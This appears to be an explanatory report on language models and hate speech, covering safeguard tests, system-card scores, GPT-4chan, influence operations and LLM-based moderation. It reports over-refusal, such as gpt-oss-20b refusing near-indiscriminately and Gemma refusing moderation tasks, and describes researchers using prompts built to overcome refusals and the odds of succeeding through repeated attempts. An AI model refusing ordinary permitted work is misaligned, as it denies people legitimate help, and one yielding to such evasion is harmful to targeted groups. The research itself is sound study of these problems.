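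The models did worst on document summaries and best on survey questions. Some summaries set out arguments for hateful theories with no counterargument or warning. Such summaries are hard to judge, because a faithful summary of a hateful article is itself hateful, and a researcher who studies propaganda may need one. The request for supporting talking points is much easier to judge. The ADL also found that fairly straightforward requests for video scripts could produce antisemitic conspiracy theories in a character's voice, so at least some failures did not need a contrived prompt.

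Part of the index depends on how antisemitism is defined, which is disputed. It has separate categories for anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist content, and the models generally handled classic anti-Jewish myths better than content in the other two categories. A model could lose marks in the anti-Zionist category for treating opposition to Zionism as a political opinion, even if its answer is not antisemitic under the Jerusalem Declaration. The dispute doesn't affect the results for Holocaust denial or myths about Jewish control of banks.

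### Seven open-weight models under pressure

The ADL's open-weight study covered hate speech along with other dangers, while Münker and Sartori's 2026 conference paper, *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models*, focused on antisemitic text. They collected 100 texts from each of seven models in the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Mixtral families, using unpublished prompts designed to overcome refusals. A classifier trained on Twitter posts then scored each text for hate from 0 to 1.

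The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 had the highest average score, 0.691. The largest Llama 3.1 model in the test followed at 0.377, and the other five models ranged from 0.162 to 0.289. These averages are not failure rates, because an average of 0.377 could mean that the classifier scored about 38 of 100 texts near 1 and the rest near 0, or that it gave all 100 a score near 0.377.

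Münker and Sartori conclude that three of the seven models consistently produced harmful content, though they give no threshold for "consistently". They also found that larger models were no safer, and two of the larger ones produced the two worst results. However, seven models are too few to establish a general rule about size, especially as the researchers adapted parts of their prompts to each model.

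The texts are more informative than the scores. Some imitated scholarship and cited well-known Holocaust deniers as if they were historians, while others used slang and hashtags. A classifier trained on tweets may well score the mock-scholarly texts too low, in which case the averages understate the problem, but the study has no human labels to check this against. Münker and Sartori infer from the consistency of the texts that the models learned from extremist literature. That is plausible given what Gehman and colleagues found in GPT-2's training pages, but Münker and Sartori did not examine the training data.

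These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. A company can retire a hosted model, but anyone who wants hateful text can keep using copies of an older open-weight model after its developer has improved the safeguards in newer releases.

### What system cards report about newer hosted models

When developers release a hosted model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's safety tests. The cards are more recent than the ADL's tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5, models that are now several generations old. OpenAI builds its main tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and runs them without the separate filters. The score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policy, so a rebuttal can count as a success. The table gives OpenAI's scores for hate in three documents from April, May and August 2026.

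| Model | April | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.943 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.868 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | – | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.982 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 0.965 |

GPT-5.5 Instant broke the policy in about 17% of answers according to the May card, and in none according to the August document. Both figures describe the version from its launch, so the difference does not reflect an improvement in the model. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, and that scores from different documents are generally not comparable. Comparisons within one column are safer, and they do not show steady progress. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on hate but slightly better on harassment, at 0.822 against 0.790.

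The August differences may be very small. A test of 57 conversations would give scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965 for zero, one and two failures. If the test was that short, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna differ by a single answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across the difficult text conversations. On requests that combined text with images, Astra's hate score was lower than Sol's, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, on 17 November. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 generally performed like its earlier models on prompts related to its usage policy, which covers far more than hate.

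The cards don't show how often these models would write hateful text in everyday use. OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations, so the failure rates should be lower in ordinary traffic, and its filters may catch some of the remaining failures. However, OpenAI also wrote the policy and graded the answers itself, so the evaluation was not independent.

There is also less evidence about determined users than the cards' general claims of robustness suggest. OpenAI found that Astra resisted prompts designed to defeat refusals much better than its predecessor did, but the fixed set of prompts used in that test covered biology, violence and cybersecurity. The training may carry over to hate speech, but the test did not measure this.

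### The cost of refusing too much

A developer could bring the rate of hateful answers close to zero by making a model refuse any request that mentions race, religion or sexuality. But the model would also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. This would especially affect people with good reasons to discuss hate, because their requests contain the same words that make hateful requests recognisable. For example, a moderator may need an explanation of a coded insult, a pupil may ask why people believed a myth about Jews, or someone who has received an abusive message may want help answering it.

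Gpt-oss-20b came close to this extreme in the ADL's test. OpenAI and Anthropic now measure over-refusal alongside harmful answers, because it is easy to improve one at the expense of the other. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. Anthropic describes over-refusal in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as very low. These results cover many subjects, so a model could do well overall and still be too cautious with some, such as reclaimed slurs.

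### Choosing the least protected model

Hosted models now appear to refuse or defuse most requests for hate speech. Even on OpenAI's deliberately hard conversations, the highest failure rate for hate in the April, May and August documents was about 19%, for the older GPT-5.1 Thinking. The August rates were all below 4%. People who think the danger is exaggerated can cite these rates and the fact that the most worrying results come from older or smaller models.

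A person who wants hateful text can try several models and use whichever one complies, so the weakest available safeguard matters more to them than the typical one. In Münker and Sartori's test, the worst model's hate score was more than four times the best one's. Safeguards on hosted models vary too, as Grok's record in 2025 showed.

Safeguards are more likely to fail when a user tries repeatedly. If every attempt had the 14% chance of success that the ADL found for Holocaust denial, a user who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance actually differs between models, so some would probably comply almost at once and others never would. Someone using a downloaded model can keep trying in private, while a series of rejected requests to a hosted model leaves a record that the company can act on.

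Downloading a less protected model takes some effort, and the model may write less well, but neither drawback is large for someone producing hate speech. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor who worked on the 2026 tampering study, told the University of Waterloo that the top open-weight models often come close to the best hosted ones. A two-sentence hateful post doesn't require the best model anyway. Capability matters more for the hacking and biological research that the newest filters guard against, where a stronger model could give an attacker much more help.

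The ADL wants developers to explain how they will enforce safety rules on people who use open-weight models, and governments to require independent audits. Audits could improve future models, but rules are much harder to enforce once someone has downloaded a model. Microsoft, for example, offers a separate safety filter, which the ADL notes is optional.

Safeguards on hosted models are probably most effective against accidental hate and casual requests, and least effective against people willing to look elsewhere. How much hateful text they prevent overall depends on how many people give up after a refusal, which none of these tests measured.

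## What is known about use outside the laboratory

Tests of safeguards can show that a model will write hate speech on request, but not how many people ask for it, where they post it or who reads it. The evidence on those points comes from an experiment on a live forum, reports by companies and campaigners, and estimates of how much online text is machine-generated.

Warnings about language models often say the models will produce hate "at scale". The phrase covers four separately measurable things. The number of posts determines how much work moderators have. Variety of wording matters because a platform can delete a thousand identical posts with one rule, but not a thousand worded differently. Fit is how well a post suits its target, as when an insult draws on someone's job or recent bereavement. Reach is the number of people who see the post. Most of the evidence concerns only one or two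 of these.

### GPT-4chan

The clearest case of a language model posting hate in bulk is GPT-4chan, which Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, built in 2022. He retrained GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users write racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. The training data was a public archive of about 134.5 million posts, covering three and a half years up to 2019. According to The Next Web, Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system so that the model could reply in existing threads.

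Kilcher then set up a bot that automatically posted the model's output on /pol/, through a connection that made it appear to be in the Seychelles. The bot ran for 48 hours, joined by nine more for the last 24. Together, the ten bots posted about 15,000 replies in a day, roughly one a minute each, and accounted for more than 10% of all posts on the board. Kilcher then improved the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

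Users became suspicious of the Seychelles bot mainly because it posted all over the board at a rate few people could match and left many replies with no text. Real users also post replies without text, but they usually attach an image, which the model could not do. Some users suspected a bot and others blamed government agents. By Kilcher's account, most never realised that nine other bots were running.

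Published counts of the posts differ, but they are easy to reconcile. The Gradient (2022) reports 15,000 posts in one 24-hour period and more than 30,000 in total over a few days. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* gives "more than 1,500" for the 24 hours. This is almost certainly an error, because the board received around 150,000 posts a day and 1,500 would have been 1% of them, not 10%. The Next Web's figure is missing a digit and reads "15,00". Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, gives the size of the training set as over 134 million posts in one place and over 3.5 million in another. The smaller number may come from the three and a half years that the archive covers.

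GPT-4chan is strong evidence that one person with a free model can produce a large number of posts, since it wrote a tenth of the posts on a busy forum for a day. It is fair evidence that such posts can blend in. Kilcher said the model could respond to context, and users argued for two days about who was behind the posts. But blending in was easy here because the model had been trained on posts from the same board. Nobody published a measure of how varied the posts were or how many people read them. The critics' figure of 30,000 hateful comments is the total number of posts, and nobody seems to have counted how many were hateful.

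Researchers disagreed about whether the experiment had done any harm. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, said no ethics board would have approved it, because it exposed people, including teenagers, to harmful content without their knowledge or consent. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), Kilcher called the project a "prank" and replied that bots and very bad language were "completely expected on /pol/". He also asked critics for one concrete instance of harm. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots might have pushed somebody further into extremism. Neither side had data on how the posts affected readers.

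The model's release was a separate dispute. Oakden-Rayner saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan and testing it, and objected mainly to letting anyone download it. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, removed access, and by then others had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher pointed out that the bots' code, which was harder to write than the model was to train, had stayed private. The Gradient's article argued in reply that the released model still saved a would-be harasser several steps. That seems right, though many programmers could have done those steps themselves, since the original model and the archive of posts were already free to download.

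Some people defended Kilcher for drawing attention to a real danger. Most of the AI researchers who commented were critical, and by 5 July 2022 a statement condemning the deployment had 360 signatures. Percy Liang of Stanford, one of its organisers, accepted that researchers could have good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text but thought this deployment had none. Another critic, whom Vee cites, argued that Kilcher had chosen GPT-J because OpenAI would have banned anyone who tried this with GPT-3.

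Kilcher also argued that the method would not work on most websites because they require users to log in, and said that even 4chan had blocked the bots. His argument is reasonable for one person with a script, but weaker for someone who can obtain accounts in bulk.

### Accounts in bulk

In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts posted machine-written text and stolen pictures, replied to one another, and promoted suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer found the network because some accounts had posted, apparently by accident, the chatbot's stock phrases about being an AI language model. The same search would have missed a more careful operator who removed those phrases. Fox8's main purpose was not hate, but it shows that someone could already run more than a thousand fake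 accounts with a hosted model.

X (formerly Twitter) reported a far larger number in August 2026. It counted 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). About 200 of them had posted about American data centres and energy policy. X suspected that the operators had made some of their pictures with ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*.

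The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, identified at least 59 of the accounts that X had described as Chinese bots. They had published 90 posts over a few days in January, and none of the posts had received any engagement. Linvill may have missed some accounts, but his findings suggest that almost nobody saw the campaign.

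X's report is evidence that an operator can hold a very large number of accounts. It is not evidence about hate speech, and the headline number doesn't measure how much text a language model wrote for those accounts. Comparable figures are scarce. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes the announcement as X's first public takedown in years.

### What OpenAI sees of its own users

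OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned for covert influence operations, which are campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. It can match text from its models to posts on social media because it keeps records of what the models wrote and can search for the same words. Such a match is better evidence than the result of an AI-text detector, which can only guess from style.

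The reports describe a common method in which an operator asks ChatGPT for a batch of short comments, and many seemingly unrelated accounts then post them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one network whose operators often specified the number of comments, a length limit and a colloquial tone. Instructions that OpenAI found in an operation about Argentina required each fake account to post 20 times a day. These cases show that people use models to vary the wording of comments, though OpenAI does not measure how much the comments in a batch differ.

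The table covers five operations from the reports of February, June and August 2026. The last column gives OpenAI's rating on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

| Operation | Main subject | Known audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (February) | Defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Single-digit engagement for typical Facebook posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
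| No Bell (February) | Criticism of the US and its allies in Africa | About 3,000 followers for one page, almost none for three others; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (February) | Praise for Russia and criticism of Ukraine | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts in one batch | High 3 |
| Tech and Tariffs (June) | Criticism of US tariffs and technology policy | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 |
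| International Burke Institute (August) | Promotion of a supposed think tank that favoured Russia | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 followers for most Telegram channels | Low 3 |

The two highest ratings depend on news sites that published the operations' longer articles, not on the batches of comments.

Fish Food comes closest to a controlled comparison of reach. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than two thousand times as many views as the least-viewed. The account that posted the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers, and the one that posted the least-viewed had 827. OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the text being machine-written. Six tweets are very few, and they were not identical,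 but it is hard to attribute such a large difference in views to wording.

A larger set of numbers comes from a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement, and who asked the model to edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". One report listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The operators had a motive to exaggerate their results to their superiors, so the low figure is fairly believable. But the posts that OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models. The user's reports described hundreds of staff and experiments with Chinese open-weight models, so it is unknown how much of the text was written by people rather than models.

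The same user's activity is a rare example of what happens after a refusal. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. By the user's assessment, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, and the surviving posts that OpenAI found had hardly any viewers. The refusal did not stop the campaign, and the platforms' action against the accounts probably did more to limit it. However, the behaviour of one determined organisation with a large staff is a poor guide to how a casual user would react.

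Very little of the material in these reports is hate speech. Most of it concerns wars, tariffs, electricity prices and the reputations of governments. The earlier campaign in OpenAI's *Operation "Nine–emdash Line"* (2025) was similar, with posts about the South China Sea, Hong Kong and American politics. The August campaign, in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), mostly promoted the supposed think tank.

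The main exception is Tech and Tariffs, whose operators also generated comments repeating antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish money and public opinion. OpenAI says they produced large batches of comments on a range of topics, but does not say how many were antisemitic or how many people saw the antisemitic ones. The Chinese operations also harassed dissidents, but much of this harassment was about politics and was not hate speech. Some posts about three dissidents used homophobic language, which attacks people for their identity, but OpenAI did not say that a model had written them. The June report also covers a separate Chinese campaign that mainly blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. Its operators asked ChatGPT for comments insulting the dissident Li Ying, but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

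These reports cover only accounts that OpenAI noticed, investigated and chose to write about, and its investigators seem to have concentrated on foreign governments and organised fraud. A person who uses ChatGPT to torment a classmate would not appear in them, nor would anyone who works entirely with a downloaded model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the operators OpenAI catches may use several companies' models, so its records may show only part of what they produced. The reports are therefore weak evidence that hateful use is rare, though they are good evidence that people spread machine-written comments through many accounts and that most such comments find few readers.

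### Hateful posts that did find an audience

CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism on social media, collected the most detailed set of AI-made hateful posts. Its *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) covers 307 items posted between January 2025 and February 2026. Together they had more than 30 million views, an average of about 98,000 each, and over 2.8 million likes, comments and other interactions. The typical item probably had fewer views than the average, because a few posts with millions of views would account for much of the total.

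This is far greater reach than anything in OpenAI's reports. But 79.2% of the items came from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, which are built around video and pictures. A language model may have written the words for some of the clips and songs, but the figures don't separate writing from images and sound, so they provide little evidence about hateful text.

The sample was not random either. CyberWell searched for antisemitic keywords, applied a specialised dictionary, and had trained analysts review each item. This method finds popular posts more easily than obscure ones, which would raise the average number of views, and it is more likely to miss posts that use no known keyword. CyberWell also used the IHRA definition of antisemitism, with two categories of its own added. That definition is disputed, so some of CyberWell's choices could be disputed too. This probably affects only a minority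 of the items, since 75.6% involved stereotypes or conspiracy theories about Jews and 33.2% called for or justified violence against them, with some items counted in both categories.

Of the 307 items, 98.4% dated from June 2025 or later, leaving about five from the first five months. CyberWell describes this as a sharp turning point in both volume and public acceptance, and links its start to Israel's war with Iran that June. A real increase is likely, because tools for making video had become easier to use and the war gave people a subject. But its size is uncertain, because CyberWell may also have searched harder or become better at recognising AI-made material.

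Platforms had removed 63.5% of the items by the time of the report. The rates varied widely by platform, as the table shows. CyberWell gives percentages rather than counts for each platform, so the item counts here are calculated from those percentages.

| Platform | Items (approximate) | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 28.1% |
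| X | 25 | 20% |

X's removal rate is only a rough indication because it is based on about 25 items, five of which X had removed. CyberWell warns against reading much into the overall rate. The set contained unusually few posts from X and an unusually large share of violent posts, which platforms remove more readily. CyberWell is a trusted flagger for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, so those companies give weight to its reports. If CyberWell reported these posts, the removal rates would be higher than for similar posts that nobody had flagged.

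A removal rate also doesn't measure how quickly platforms remove posts. Some posts that glorified violence got hundreds of thousands or millions of views before a platform took them down. Most of what stayed online was implicit hate, which relied on jokes, coded language or a label such as "satire".

The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Rabbis Spread Antisemitism on TikTok* (2026), an entry in an incident database, records another case, in which at least 49 TikTok accounts used AI-made rabbis to repeat antisemitic stereotypes and conspiracy theories. The accounts had more than 950,000 followers and 10 million likes. The false identities suited the message unusually well, because viewers who believed the rabbis were real would think they were hearing Jews confirm the stereotypes. But the followers had come for videos of a person talking, and a written post could not have deceived them in the same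 way.

Pictures are prominent in AI-made deception more generally. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compared misleading posts made with AI to other misleading posts and found images in 54% of the AI-made ones and 26% of the rest. The AI-made posts were also less often negative in tone, perhaps because more of them were meant to entertain. AI-made text may be just as common, but readers and researchers may fail to recognise it, whereas artificial pictures are often easy to spot.

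### How much online text machines write

Two studies have tried to measure machine-written text across whole sites. They indicate how common such text had become and how large the errors in measuring it are, though neither was designed to find hate speech.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained an AI-text detector on examples from 12 language models and ran it on about 2.4 million posts. The table gives the share of posts it classified as machine-written at the start and end of the study period, and the share of human-written posts it wrongly classified as machine-written. The period ended in July 2024 for Reddit and October 2024 for the other two sites.

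| Site | January 2022 | End of period | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% | 1.82% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.70% |

The increases on Medium, which publishes essays, and Quora, where users answer questions, are far too large for these errors to explain. The result for Reddit is much less certain. If the detector wrongly flags 1.70% of human comments, most of the 2.45% could be mistakes, and the true share would be about 0.8%. Few people used language models in January 2022, so that month's 1.31% could serve as the error rate instead, which would make the true share about 1.2%. Both estimates are so small that an error of half a percentage point would change either by about half.

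Sun and colleagues also trained the detector to count human-written text that a model had polished as AI-generated. The figures for Medium and Quora therefore include posts by people who used a chatbot to correct their grammar, and don't mean that machines composed nearly two-fifths of the posts.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, used a different method on texts posted in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. Their detector uses a language model to calculate how probable a text is, then compares the result with those for altered versions of the same text. They accepted only results above 0.99 and ignored texts shorter than 250 tokens (words or pieces of words). The length limit alone reduced the number of comments from 38 million to 9 million.

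Even so, La Cava and colleagues found machine-written comments in many communities, with monthly peaks of 8.46% in a forum for teenagers, 6.33% in one for science questions and 1.28% in one about politics. Lowering the detector's threshold to 0.95 doubled the overall estimate, so the true level could be well above what they report. The detector may also have mistaken human writing for machine writing. In the forum for teenagers, it found signs of machine-written text from before ChatGPT existed. The researchers attribute these posts to older, cruder programs because they were repetitive and lacked punctuation, but teenagers typing carelessly could equally have written some of them.

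La Cava and colleagues compared the votes that human and machine-written comments received in 102 combinations of community and month. The scores differed reliably in 26 combinations, and machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on Medium, where posts that looked human received more likes and comments. Neither study could fully account for the author's popularity, so it remains unclear whether machine authorship helps or harms a post's reach.

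These studies are a poor basis for estimating hate speech. They leave out short posts or deal mainly with sites where people write at length, while much online abuse is only a sentence or two. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments in discussion forums expressed less conflict than human ones and, across most communities, more admiration and approval, as chatbots tend to. Text from a model like GPT-4chan would read quite differently, and a detector might miss it. The data also end in 2024, and the current shares are probably higher because language models have improved a great deal since then and many more people use them.

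### The share of hate that machines write

No known study measures what share of hateful posts online is written by machines. The closest studies are about false information. *Beyond speculation* (2025) ran AI-text detection on several collections of disinformation and news in many languages. In one collection, the proportion of machine-written texts differed between platforms and was lowest on X. These figures can't be assumed to apply to hate speech, because false news stories are usually longer than insults and serve a different purpose.

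Measuring the share of hate speech that machines write would be difficult even with a good random sample. Suppose that machines wrote 100 of 10,000 hateful posts, and that a detector recognised 98% of those but also flagged 1.7% of the posts that people had written. It would correctly flag 98 posts and wrongly flag about 168. A researcher who counted every flagged post as machine-written would report a share of 2.7%, when the true share was 1%. The errors would probably be larger on very short posts.

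Developers of hosted models could avoid much of this problem by comparing a sample of hateful posts with their own records, as OpenAI did for comments in influence campaigns. Several companies would have to cooperate and search what their customers had written, which raises a privacy concern. Their records would also contain nothing from downloaded models, which a person planning to post hate in bulk has good reason to prefer.

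## How well language models moderate

A platform can remove a hateful post without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. It only has to judge whether the post breaks its rules. On large platforms, a classifier or a general language model usually does this first.

### Labelled posts or a written policy

To build a classifier, developers have people label thousands of posts as hateful or acceptable. They then repeatedly adjust a model, usually a small one, to bring its scores closer to those labels, until it gives high scores to posts that resemble the hateful examples. Developers then choose the score above which a post counts as hateful. The classifier's rule comes from the people who labelled the posts, because the program contains no definition of hate speech.

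To moderate with a general language model, a platform puts its written rules and the post in a prompt that asks for a verdict, and sometimes for reasons. The platform's software then extracts the verdict from the model's answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) used the IHRA definition and its examples as their policy, which came to 767 tokens.

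The classifier is cheaper and faster than the language model. It processes only the post and returns a number, while the language model must also process the policy and may then write a paragraph of explanation. For a post of 40 tokens, a 767-token policy makes the input about twenty times as long. Operators can avoid some of this work by storing the processed policy, but small differences in cost add up on a big platform. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, which is over 5,000 a second.

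A language model is much easier to change than a classifier. A platform that loosens its rules, as Meta did in January 2025, can edit the prompt the same day. A classifier would need new labelled examples, and Patel and colleagues mention an antisemitism detector that took about 22,000.

A language model can also give reasons for its verdict, which a moderator can check and a user can dispute. Some of the explanations that Patel and colleagues collected included requests for more context, which are useful to a reviewer and which a score alone can't convey. But the explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the verdict. Patel and colleagues cite earlier research that found such explanations often unhelpful or untrustworthy.

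Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, describe the "moderation endpoints" of OpenAI and Mistral as language models with extra training for moderation. The endpoints return scores for categories such as hate and harassment, and the customer doesn't supply a policy.

Google will close Perspective, its classifier, at the end of December 2026. It launched in 2017, when The New York Times adopted it to open comments on more articles, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Google stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026 and won't help customers move to another service. In its closing notice, Google explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool has fallen. On Discourse's support forum, one person replied that customers already use a language model instead because they can adapt it to each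 community. A forum owner there found a small Gemini model inadequate, but another user pointed out that the model was several versions out of date.

### A test on antisemitic tweets

Patel and colleagues tested whether a written policy can replace thousands of labels. They gave eight open-weight models 11,315 English tweets from 2019 to 2023, all from conversations about Jews, Israel or antisemitism. Human annotators using the IHRA definition had labelled 1,953 of them (17%) as antisemitic.

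The best result was an F1 of 0.66, from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the flagged tweets were acceptable and about a third of the antisemitic ones were missed. To reach this score, the researchers wrote a prompt that led the model through five steps, which included checking for sarcasm and quotation and deciding whether the tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. They also ran every tweet 30 times and took the majority verdict.

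On an earlier version of the dataset, with 6,941 tweets, the same model scored 0.72 from a single run and 0.73 from 30. The detector, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 22,000 examples, had scored 0.70. Patel and colleagues took that figure from the other team's paper and don't claim that their prompt is better in general. The two designs look about equal here, and the extra runs cost more money but raised the score by only 0.01.

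It is less clear that the models followed the policy. Adding IHRA's examples to its short definition improved most of the models but made two of them worse. Dropping the step that told the model to check each tweet against the definition seemed to improve most models slightly. The models had probably learned a notion of antisemitism in training and relied on it along with the prompt. A platform that preferred the Jerusalem Declaration couldn't assume that putting that text in the prompt instead would change the verdicts.

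Safety training also interfered with moderation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to give a usable answer about 15% of the time, because it refused, answered something like "potentially", or exceeded the length limit. The main single-run comparison excluded every tweet on which any model had failed, leaving 8,555. A platform would need a fallback for such posts because it can't leave them out. The five-step prompt, however, nearly eliminated refusals.

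The researchers then examined 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. They attributed 28% of these errors to tone, offensive language or stereotypes, 25% to quotation and news reports, and 21% to opinions. One tweet accused Israel of using its weapons for genocide. All eight models labelled it antisemitic, although the annotators, applying the IHRA definition, had not. The models also misclassified tweets that a person would rarely get wrong, such as ones that misspelled "likes" in a way that produced a slur or mentioned the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

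Some of the remaining errors arose partly because the models received only the text of each tweet, while the annotators could also open links, pictures and replies. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better, though they still couldn't judge pictures that weren't included in their input.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes asked a different question, which was whether a post's fate depends on the system that a platform happens to choose. They built sentences from interchangeable parts. Each began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and attached a hateful phrase. Most then added one of 70 endings that encouraged hostility, from mild hints to specific calls to action. The number of hateful sentences was therefore:

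2 openings × 125 groups × 54 phrases × 71 endings (including none) = 958,500

The paper mentions 55 phrases, but its total is consistent only with 54. Positive and neutral sentences, added for comparison, brought the set to more than 1.3 million sentences. The researchers ran the set through the OpenAI and Mistral endpoints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The next table gives the highest and lowest averages for sentences about four targets, worded identically except for the target.

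| Target | Highest average | Lowest average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke people" | 0.943 | 0.417 | 0.526 |
| Christians | 0.970 | 0.588 | 0.382 |
| Asians | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Black people, named by the worst slur | 1.000 | 0.810 | 0.190 |

Mistral's endpoint gave the highest score in every row, tying with Claude in the last. The systems agreed most about slurs, sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about groups defined by education, class or a shared interest. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation between systems was above 0.2.

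These gaps overstate the disagreement in one respect, because a score of 0.6 doesn't mean the same thing in every system. The Mistral endpoint's cut-off for flagging a sentence appeared to be about 0.63, and OpenAI's about 0.40. Perspective measures toxicity and gives no verdict. Cut-offs also varied within some systems. Claude and GPT-4o classified nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hateful, whatever score they gave it, but required a higher score for other groups.

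Not every difference between groups is unfair. Some of the targets were interest groups, such as animal rights activists, which few platforms protect, so a low score for insulting them may be correct. The disagreement about Christians is harder to defend, because almost every definition of hate speech covers religion.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the systems no definition of hate because they wanted to see what each one treats as hate by default. A shared policy might make the general language models agree more, but the endpoints and Perspective can't take one. The study has no human ratings of the sentences, so it can't establish which system is right. In Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they say they are now comparing the systems' ratings with human ones. Fasching adds that Facebook, Instagram and X don't disclose which models they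 use, but thinks it "highly likely" that they use or are considering these or similar ones.

Some of the widest disagreements between systems were over friendly sentences. When a sentence praised a group but named it with a racial slur, Claude's average scores ran from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Moderating by Claude's scores would remove a lot of reclaimed language, while moderating by OpenAI's would let through a sarcastic compliment. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.03 on OpenAI's. The paper counts the high score as a false positive, but many moderators would want to see that post.

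Template sentences in English lack the in-jokes, coded terms and earlier messages in a thread that give real posts their meaning. Systems whose results differ this much on plain statements are unlikely to be more consistent on implied hate speech.

### Swearing as a shortcut

Detectors go wrong partly because they treat swearing as a sign of hate. In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues tested this with short English sentences, both hateful and harmless, with and without profanity. They ran the sentences through Perspective, four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained for moderation. Then they edited the sentences and ran them again.

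When Ye and colleagues masked the swearwords in hateful sentences, every detector became less accurate, and Perspective's accuracy fell the most. This is limited evidence because, as they acknowledge, a sentence may really be less hateful without the swearword. They also added a stray swearword to the end of harmless sentences, and accuracy fell sharply across the models. This result is more convincing because the added word can't have made the sentences hateful. Adding a swearword to sentences that were already hateful made little difference to the language models' accuracy.

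The larger models lost more accuracy on the harmless sentences than the smaller ones did. Asking a model to reason before answering reduced this loss in larger models but often increased it in smaller ones. Llama Guard 3 performed best, so specialised training seems to teach a distinction that general training leaves unclear. Perspective's result is less surprising, because it scores toxicity rather than hate speech.

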